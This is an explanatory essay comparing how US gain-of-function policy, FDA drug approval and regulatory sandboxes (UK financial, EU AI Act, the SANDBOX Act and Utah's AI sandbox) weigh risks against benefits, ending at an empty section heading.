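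A separate federal programme does cover private laboratories, but only if they handle pathogens on an official list. In April 2021, an institution voluntarily told the programme about planned experiments that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. Seven months later, officials added certain hybrids of the COVID-19 and original SARS viruses to the list. They did not add the COVID-19 virus itself, because the programme's reporting and laboratory rules would have slowed testing and the development of treatments during the pandemic. A list gives laboratories clear rules, but officials can add only the dangers they already know about.

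### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that merged P3CO with the rules on dual-use research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* says institutions had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accused researchers of using subjective interpretations to evade oversight.

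The science office missed its deadline. Reason (2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as seeing no practical reason for the delay. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the government had meanwhile suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

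The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The 2017 framework had listed almost the same seven, but only as reasons for the panel to take extra care.

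Some case-by-case judgement remains. Projects that might produce one of the outcomes go to a single independent board, which must advise whether they fall under the ban. The old panel could find a project dangerous and still recommend it as worth the risk, whereas the new board mainly judges whether a project is dangerous enough to prohibit. Benefits still count to some extent, because a footnote requires a project's contribution to vaccines or treatments to be weighed against the possible harm. The funding agency still makes the final decision after the board advises it.

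The policy does more about referrals. Researchers must state in writing whether their project could produce a banned outcome, and their institution must certify the answer. The funding agency checks these statements, and the board may audit up to 25% of those that report no problem, although the policy sets no minimum. An institution can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years over a false statement. The policy also defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, which rules out remote possibilities, but experts could still disagree. Reviewers' names will be public. The funding ban doesn't cover private research, which the government says it needs new legislation to stop. The policy also generally allows purely computational work, including the design of new organisms.

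Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on possible consequences. This should make it harder for a poorly understood virus to escape review, but it also makes it harder for researchers to tell in advance what they may do. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter controls, said the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports similar warnings that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. GAO had worried that vague wording would let dangerous projects avoid review,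 while these scientists worry that it will stop safe ones. Both can happen under the same rule if confident researchers interpret it narrowly and cautious ones avoid any work it might cover.

The new board should decide within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. It was due to be set up by mid-October 2026. On its page in early December, ASPR listed no reviews under the new policy and said only that a federally funded research centre would run the board, with details to follow. In July, NIH had told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects would stay suspended until NIH set its own requirements. By then, the suspension had stopped ten times as many projects as the P3CO panel ever reviewed.

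## Drug approval: staged testing and a veto over release

The FDA decides about 50 times a year whether a completely new medicine may go on sale in the United States. Unlike the pathogen panel, it has a legal veto, regardless of who paid for the research. It has also been making these decisions long enough for researchers to study both its mistakes and its delays.

### Permission before testing and before sale

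A company needs permission before it gives a new drug to people and again before it sells the drug. The National Academies' *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) describes how these requirements began. Under a 1906 law, the government could seize a harmful drug only after it had reached the market. In 1937 a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to notify the FDA before testing a drug on humans and to submit proof of safety before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof of effectiveness and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. Until then, an application had taken effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

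Permission for human testing still works the older way. The company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The trial may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics board has approved it. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, human testing is permitted until prohibited, while sale is prohibited until permitted. The difference is easier to defend given how many people each step exposes to the drug. A first trial may involve 50 volunteers under close observation, and the FDA can halt it at any point, whereas millions of people may take a drug in the year after its release.

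Trials then proceed in three phases, each with more people than the last. The success rates below are estimates by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Typical size | Main question | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people | Which doses are safe enough to study further? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | 29% |
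| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat a placebo or the existing treatment? | 58% |
| Application | No new trial | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Together these rates mean that about one in 13 drugs entering phase 1 is eventually approved. The FDA can approve most of the applications it receives without being lenient, because companies know roughly what evidence it will want and abandon most weak drugs long before they apply.

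### The decision and what follows it

An application contains the results of every trial, usually including the records of individual patients. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists reanalyse the data instead of relying on the company's summary, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites.

In difficult cases, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the drug in public and usually vote, though the vote does not bind the agency. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which a higher share of favourable votes made approval more likely and faster. When the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it was usually more cautious than they were.

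The FDA then compares benefits with risks, without a formula. It considers how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how strong the evidence of benefit is, and whether warnings or restrictions could make the risks acceptable. It may approve a cancer drug that causes hair loss and dangerous infections, but it would reject a headache pill with the same side effects.

Drug approval is a limited public interest test because it covers the health of the people who will take the drug but leaves out most other effects on society. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, quotes the FDA's statement that it has no legal authority over drug prices. The agency also does not normally ask where a company makes its drug or whether the country needs another factory.

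If the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, and the company may fix them and apply again. In 2025 the FDA published more than 200 such letters from earlier years. These letters and the FDA's published reviews of approved drugs give applicants far more precedent to learn from than the pathogen panel provided.

The FDA continues to supervise drugs after approval because trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases. Companies must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can order new studies, change the warnings, restrict who may receive the drug or take it off the market. The overview article *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* gives the example of fluoroquinolone antibiotics, which had been in use for decades when the FDA warned in 2016 of side effects that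 could be disabling and permanent.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a company already selling its drug has less reason to hurry with further studies. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, which examined drugs approved in 2020, questions how well the FDA can make companies finish these studies on time and adds that the results have not consistently reached medical practice quickly.

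### Fees and deadlines

In the 1980s, companies and patients complained that the FDA was too slow. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA to review their drugs and the FDA commits to deadlines. In fiscal year 2026, filing an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million.

The agency first spends 60 days checking that the application is complete. It then aims to decide 90% of applications for novel drugs within ten months, or within six months if the drug could greatly improve treatment of a serious condition. A company therefore waits about a year for an ordinary review and eight months for a priority one. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

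The FDA's drug centre approved 50 novel drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025. At a 91% approval rate, this implies a little over 50 applications a year. The agency met its deadline for 94% of the drugs it approved in 2024 and approved 74% of them in the first round of review.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of the drugs approved had used at least one expedited route or special designation, such as the one for rare-disease drugs.

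Companies spend far longer on trials than the FDA spends on its review. Phase 3 alone can take up to four years. Cutting a ten-month review in half would bring a drug to patients five months sooner, but requiring one more large trial could delay it by years. The amount of evidence the FDA requires therefore affects how long a drug takes to reach patients more than the speed of the review does.

### How much evidence to demand

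A trial can mislead in either direction, because patients improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. By convention, regulators set the statistical threshold so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

A stricter threshold leads to more wrongful refusals unless the company enlarges the trial, which takes longer. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that the best compromise depends on the disease. Their model chooses the threshold and the size of the trial that together minimise the expected harm to patients:

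Expected harm = ½ (*Nc*₁α + *nc*₁) + ½ (*Nc*₂β + γ*nNc*₂)

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease and *n* is the number of patients who get the drug in the trial. The first bracket applies if the drug is useless. With probability α the FDA approves it anyway, and all *N* patients suffer side effects that reduce each patient's health by *c*₁. The *n* patients in the trial suffer these side effects whatever the FDA decides.

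The second bracket applies if the drug works. The FDA wrongly refuses it with probability β, in which case every patient bears *c*₂, the burden of the disease. The last term is the harm from delay, since each extra participant lengthens the trial and keeps everyone else waiting. The halves come from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not.

The version of the model in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) rates a disease's severity from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability, and sets the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so wrongly refusing a drug for it does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one. For prostate cancer, which scores 0.05, wrongful approval does slightly more harm.

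| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients given the drug in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

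The figures published in 2019 differ slightly. Isakov and colleagues recommend a threshold between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the standard 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too loose for prostate cancer, so it makes little sense to call the FDA too cautious or too permissive in general.

The severity scores are averages, which can mislead. Early prostate cancer may need no treatment, while advanced prostate cancer is often fatal, but a single threshold would treat them alike. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that some of their categories combine distinct diseases, but say data for the subtypes were not available.

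The assumption that half of all drugs work matters more. Under that assumption, with a 27.9% threshold, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that pass would be useless. If only one in ten of the drugs tested worked, about 72% of those that pass would be useless.

A looser threshold might worsen the pool of drugs that companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models companies that decide which drugs to test by comparing the cost of a trial with the reward for approval. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. At a 2.5% threshold, testing a drug that the company knows to be useless brings in $25 million on average, so the company loses money. At 27.9%, the same trial brings in $279 million on average. The paper recommends a threshold of about a quarter of the cost divided by the reward, or 1.25% in this example.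 Its answer differs so much from that of Isakov and colleagues because its model lets companies respond to the threshold, while theirs takes the supply of drugs as given.

### Deaths from waiting and deaths from hurrying

Critics of the FDA argue that its incentives push it towards refusal and delay, because newspapers can name the victims of a dangerous drug it approves, but nobody knows which people died because it delayed a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes these people as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

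Beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, are the best-known example. In November 1981 the FDA approved the beta blocker timolol to prevent deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. European doctors had used beta blockers for years. Critics often cite pharmacologist Louis Lasagna's estimate that a seven-year delay had caused as many as 119,000 American deaths.

This number is probably too high. The first large trial to show convincingly that timolol saved heart attack survivors appeared only in April 1981, seven months before the FDA approved the drug for them. Earlier trials of other beta blockers had been promising but less conclusive. American doctors could also prescribe propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA had approved for other heart problems in the 1960s. Britain's faster approvals also led to harm. Practolol went on sale there in 1970, but its maker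 withdrew it from general use a few years later because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

Still, if a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, each extra month of review leads to more than 800 deaths, even if the FDA had good reason to want more evidence.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for the opposite problem in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They reasoned that if deadlines forced the FDA to rush, the drugs it approved in the last two months before a deadline would later prove more dangerous than the rest. They found this pattern, but Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA could not reproduce their numbers. It also reports an FDA official's objection that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway.

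Carpenter acknowledged some errors, said that the FDA's records contained others, and published corrected figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later received the most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The revised percentages represent about 13 drugs approved close to a deadline and 11 others, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

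A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again found that decisions pile up before deadlines and linked this to later safety problems. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argued that the study contained errors and ignored other plausible explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the agency was partly defending itself, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

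A complicated application is likely to take until the deadline, and its drug may be riskier even if nobody rushed the review. So the studies show clearly that deadlines affect when the FDA decides, but not whether they make its decisions worse.

### Large firms, early firms and capture

Established drug companies can have an easier time with the FDA than newcomers. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter shows that this can happen without capture, although critics sometimes take it as a sign of capture. The regulator in his optimal stopping model wants to protect its reputation, which a disastrous approval would damage permanently, but patients pressure it for as long as it waits.

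Such a regulator can favour the first companies to offer a drug for a disease. Patients who have no treatment push hard for one, but a second drug relieves less of that pressure, so the regulator can take longer to examine it. The regulator can also favour large firms, because they have usually submitted many drugs before and it is less uncertain about a company whose work it knows. Both advantages can arise without improper influence by the company, so establishing capture requires evidence of how the regulator made its decisions, as well as of who gained from them.

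Industry fees, which now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, are a possible source of capture. But a company pays whether its drug succeeds or fails, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient regulator, as the clients of a commercial ethics board can. Every five years, before Congress renews the fee law, industry representatives negotiate the fees and deadlines with the FDA. This gives drug companies a regular say in how fast the agency works, but not in whether it approves a particular drug. Even without capture, a fixed fee favours large companies, although the FDA can waive it for a small company's first application.

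The approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is harder to explain innocently. The FDA used accelerated approval, a route it created in 1992 mainly for HIV drugs. This route lets a company win approval before showing that patients live longer or feel better, if it shows a change, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

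In March 2019 Biogen, the maker of Aduhelm, stopped two large trials because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After looking at more data, the company said a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial. The other trial still showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

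In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm anyway, on the grounds that it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Three committee members resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, Medicare mostly refused to pay for it outside trials, and in 2024 the company discontinued the drug.

A congressional investigation reported in 2022 that the FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in one year, and had jointly written a briefing document for the advisory committee. The investigators called the process "rife with irregularities". The FDA maintained that it had based its decision on the science.

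Carpenter's theory could explain part of this. Alzheimer's disease is common and terrible, no existing drug slowed it, and patient groups campaigned for approval. A regulator that cared only about its public reputation would have felt the same pressure. But the theory doesn't explain why the FDA worked so closely with the applicant, or why it changed the basis for approval after its advisers had rejected the original one. The severity of the disease doesn't fully justify the decision either, since Montazerhodjat and Lo would loosen the threshold for Alzheimer's only from 2.5% to about 5%. Aduhelm is therefore fairly good evidence that one company had too much influence over one decision, but weaker evidence that companies have captured the FDA as a whole. HHS's inspector general later examined 24 drugs given accelerated approval and had concerns about three of them, including Aduhelm.

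Accelerated approval may also save less time than its supporters assume. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examined drugs approved this way between 2009 and 2018 and found that the confirmatory trials were typically not much longer than the trials that supported approval. For some of these drugs, the FDA might have obtained better evidence before release without a very long wait.

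### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA began offering some companies vouchers for faster drug review, for reasons that had little to do with whether their drugs worked. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) quotes the agency describing the scheme as "accelerated drug review for companies supporting U.S. national interests". A company with a voucher could expect a decision within one or two months.

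The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities, and a drug had to serve at least one:

- responding to a public health crisis
- offering an innovative, breakthrough therapy
- meeting a large unmet medical need
- moving drug development or manufacturing to the United States
- making treatment more affordable

The first three are medical and overlap with older fast-track schemes. The other two concern industrial policy and prices, which the FDA doesn't normally consider. Drugs with vouchers still had to meet the usual standards for safety and effectiveness, so in principle the public interest test affected only how soon the FDA reached a decision.

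Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reports that Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who started the programme, argued that the agency had to try new things. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that the pilot was to cover no more than five drugs. By May 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers. Recipients included treatments for obesity, cancer, infertility, vaping addiction and drug-resistant tuberculosis, as well as an old antibiotic and an old anaesthetic that companies planned to make in the United States.

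The Center for Science in the Public Interest, which wants the FDA to end the scheme, compiled the details of the first seven approvals.

| Drug | Use | Stated reason for the voucher | Days from award to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | US manufacturing | 54 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | None found | 112 |
| Tecvayli combination | Multiple myeloma | None found | 80 |
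| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | Affordability, US manufacturing, unmet need | 133 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | Affordability, US manufacturing, unmet need | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | Affordability | 189 |
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | None found | 3 |

The average of 102 days is a poor measure of how long the reviews took, because a company could receive a voucher before it had finished its application, or when the FDA had nearly finished reviewing it. The three days for Bizengri, for example, did not cover a full evaluation. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that the scheme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs.

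Faster reviews for some drugs used staff time that others needed. The drug centre had lost 20% of its staff within a year, according to Perrone. The Center for Science in the Public Interest cites reports that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time. RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

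The short target also put pressure on the reviews. Citing seven unnamed current and former staff, Perrone reported for the Associated Press that the drug company Eli Lilly tried to shorten the usual 60-day check of its obesity pill to one week and eventually agreed with the FDA on two. When reviewers pointed out gaps in the application, a senior official reportedly told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

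However, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the agency delayed two voucher drugs: bitopertin, because of concerns about trial data and possible abuse, and the diabetes drug Tzield, after reports of harm to patients.

The sharpest dispute was over who received vouchers and why. Ten of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. According to Perrone, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk before a news conference at which President Trump was to announce that both companies would cut the prices of their obesity drugs. In April 2026 Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and the agency awarded three within six days.

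The pricing deals don't prove favouritism, because affordability was one of the official criteria and a company that cut its prices could claim to meet it. But that also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for Science in the Public Interest could find no stated reason for 13 of the 22 awards, and the FDA published its selection guide only after choosing 18 of the drugs. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether companies without a deal would have received the same treatment. Axios reported that Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, warned that the scheme would enable corruption.

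FDA officials and their critics also disagreed about who approved the drugs. Perrone reported in January that a committee of senior leaders voted on them and that the scientists who had reviewed the data had no vote. Two senior officials had declined to sign approvals after questions arose about whether the scheme was legal. According to the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026), a Democratic congressman who investigated the programme, the FDA replied that the committee only made recommendations and that the head of the drug centre decided as usual. Auchincloss complained that the FDA had not released financial disclosures for eight officials who voted on vouchers, the Associated Press (2026) reports.

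Even some companies became wary of the programme. Sanofi reportedly asked to withdraw Tzield from it after a political appointee intervened in the drug's review. Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that the commissioner had broad legal power to reorganise reviews. But he expected the programme to be short-lived, because Congress had never written it into law and a later administration could end it at once.

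The voucher programme faltered sooner than that. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA awarded no vouchers in the following six months. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, which HHS denied. By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, and its career scientists had resumed control of the timetable for the nine still in the programme.

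## Regulatory sandboxes: permission to test under supervision

In a regulatory sandbox, selected companies get temporary permission to try a new product on real customers while a regulator supervises. The regulator usually limits how many people can use the product and sometimes relaxes a rule until the test ends. Drug trials also start with a few people before expanding to many, but every new drug has to go through them, whereas most sandboxes are optional. A company rejected from a sandbox can still sell its product if it follows the ordinary rules.

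A sandbox makes each approval less risky. If only 1,000 customers may use a product, a fault can harm at most 1,000 customers, so the regulator can approve the test on weaker evidence than it would require for a full launch. The test produces evidence that nobody could have collected beforehand. A sandbox only works if the harm grows with the number of users and the regulator can stop the test without leaving lasting damage.

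### The UK's financial sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted sandboxes in 57 countries.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists five conditions. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely innovative and offer a benefit to consumers, and the firm must be ready to test it and need the sandbox's support. The consumer benefit condition resembles a public interest test. In its application guide, the FCA asks who would benefit, what risks the product brings and how the firm would reduce them. It counts benefits to businesses and markets as well as to individual customers. Possible harm to consumers or the financial system counts against an application, as does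 helping anyone get round regulations or taxes. The FCA gives no formula for weighing these factors against each other.

Firms without a licence can get a restricted one that covers only the test. The FCA can also waive or modify its own rules, explain how they apply, or promise not to take enforcement action over the agreed test, but it cannot waive an Act of Parliament. Tests are small and usually last no more than about six months. *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) reports that several of the products have been based on blockchain.

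In its 2017 review of the sandbox's first year, the FCA reported that it had received 146 applications and accepted 50. Of the accepted firms, 41 went on to test. About 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first group then moved towards a wider launch. That could mean the FCA chose firms well, or that the tests rarely kept a firm from going ahead.

Practical problems limited what some firms learned. FF News reports research in which participants described trouble finding customers willing to take part and delays in opening business bank accounts. They found the end of the process least clear. Some had no definite "graduation day", although a firm with a restricted licence needs to know when it can serve the general public.

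### More money, but is it safer?

The best-known study of the UK scheme, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), measures whether it helped firms raise money. Until 2021 the FCA admitted firms in batches, so the study could compare firms that had entered with similar ones that entered later. It found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, for example from 10% to 15% in a given period. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive, and took out more patents.

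This design is much better than comparing accepted firms with rejected ones, because the FCA was trying to pick promising firms, which might have raised more money anyway. But firms choose when to apply. A company with a finished product may apply to the sandbox and approach investors in the same few months, and some of the apparent effect could come from that timing.

The study provides little evidence about safety. Funding, survival and patents do not show whether customers lost money, and a firm can do well while selling products that are bad for its customers. To measure safety, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and later enforcement action for products that went through the sandbox with those for similar products that did not.

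If admission to the sandbox brings in capital, the FCA is giving some companies an advantage over their competitors when it decides whose idea is "genuinely innovative". Hellmann and colleagues found some benefits that spread beyond the participants, which makes that advantage easier to accept, but a rejected firm still has to compete against a rival that investors now trust more.

### Sandboxes in the EU AI Act

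The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends regulatory sandboxes to AI in every sector. The Act mostly sets fixed requirements. A company selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, must meet standards for data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. An assessment must confirm that the company has met them, but it does not consider whether the system's benefit to society justifies its risk.

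Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. A developer and the authority agree on a plan for building and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority can stop the work if it finds a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce. When the project ends, the authority writes a report that the developer can use as evidence in the ordinary assessment. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act, but it still has to pay for any harm it causes to others. Article 58 requires fair and transparent selection criteria, a decision on each application within three months and, as a rule, free access for small companies.

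Article 59 does contain a public interest condition. Inside a sandbox, a developer may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest in an area such as health, the environment, transport safety or public services, and if anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate. The developer must keep the data in an isolated environment, delete it at the end, and not use it to make decisions about the people concerned. A developer could therefore train a cancer detector on a hospital's old scans, but an advertising company could not use them to predict what patients will buy.

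Under Article 60, companies can also test some high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. They submit a plan to the authority and may begin if they get no reply within 30 days, unless national law requires explicit approval. Participants normally have to give informed consent. Tests can last up to six months and be extended once for another six, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A tool that ranks job applications can meet that last condition because a person can rank them again.

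The reversibility condition suits a self-driving car much less well. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 60a, which lets governments allow real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. The new article keeps most of the conditions in Article 60 but omits reversibility. Instead, companies and authorities must agree on a testing plan, and governments must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

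Article 46 is the closest the Act comes to case-by-case approval. A national authority may allow a particular high-risk system into use before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons of public security, human life and health, the environment or essential infrastructure. During an epidemic, for example, a health ministry might want hospitals to use a new triage system at once. The permission is temporary and covers one country, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission and other governments can object. In an emergency, police or civil protection agencies may start using a system before asking, but they must stop and discard the results if the authority then refuses. Like the FDA's priority vouchers, Article 46 allows a faster decision in the public interest without changing the safety requirements.

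### Later deadlines

The July 2026 regulation also extended deadlines, including the one for sandboxes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* gives the original sandbox deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describe the changes for high-risk systems.

| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
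| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a country waits until the last moment to open its sandbox, a hiring company would have four months before the rules take effect. The authority could take three of those months to decide whether to admit the company.

Some countries set up sandboxes early. Spain created one by decree in 2023 and chose 12 high-risk systems for it in 2025. Denmark opened one in 2024, and Norway, which is outside the EU, has run one since 2020, though both sandboxes at first dealt mainly with privacy law. At the end of 2026, the Act did not yet require any other government to have one.

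The regulation also allows the EU's AI Office to set up a sandbox. It would cover, among other things, many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as a frontier developer's chatbot. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority, so the developers of the most capable models might wait longest.

### Waivers from federal law

American proposals focus more on removing rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal regulation that hindered its AI product. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, say how it would reduce them, and explain why the benefits would outweigh them.

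The science office would pass the request to the agency responsible for the regulation. If the agency did not answer within 90 days, the office could assume that the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the head of the science office, who could overrule it. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

An agency short of staff might therefore waive its own rules by failing to reply. On appeal, a president's appointee could also overrule the specialists who know the product. Supporters can reasonably answer that an agency has little reason to give up a rule it wrote, even an outdated one, so somebody else should be able to review its refusal. But that argument supports an independent appeal better than one to the White House.

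### Utah's sandbox

Several American states already run sandboxes, including Arizona, Delaware and Texas, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Utah's has produced the most informative record on AI. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, set up in 2024, can adjust how a state rule applies to one company's product. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, whereas the science office in Cruz's bill could act alone.

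The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* lists five conditions for admission. The company must have the technical skill to run the product responsibly, enough money to meet its obligations, and a workable plan for monitoring and reducing risks. The test must be suitably small and short, and its likely benefits to consumers must outweigh the risks of adjusting a rule. This last condition is a public interest test, although it concerns consumers more than society as a whole.

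According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a healthcare company applying to the sandbox first submits a proposal of up to ten pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside experts review. Before negotiating an agreement, the office tries to make the product fail. It scores proposals against a rubric, but a company doesn't have to meet every point and can often promise to add a safeguard later. The office publishes the signed agreements and the proposals, minus confidential material, so later applicants can see what terms earlier ones had to accept.

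The first agreement, in December 2024, was with the mental health app ElizaChat. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the company got 30 days to correct the app if it accidentally provided therapy that requires a licence. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* also covers agreements with Dentacor, which uses AI to read dental X-rays, and Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 192 medicines. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* names four more companies, for a total of at least seven.

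Seven agreements in just under two years is about one every three months. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, Utah officials asked for help with about 40 new proposals. At that pace, agreements for all 40 would take about ten years. The office has recently worked faster, approving three pilots in October 2026, and many proposals may not deserve an agreement. Still, a small office doing detailed reviews would struggle to serve a whole industry.

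### From checking every prescription to checking a few

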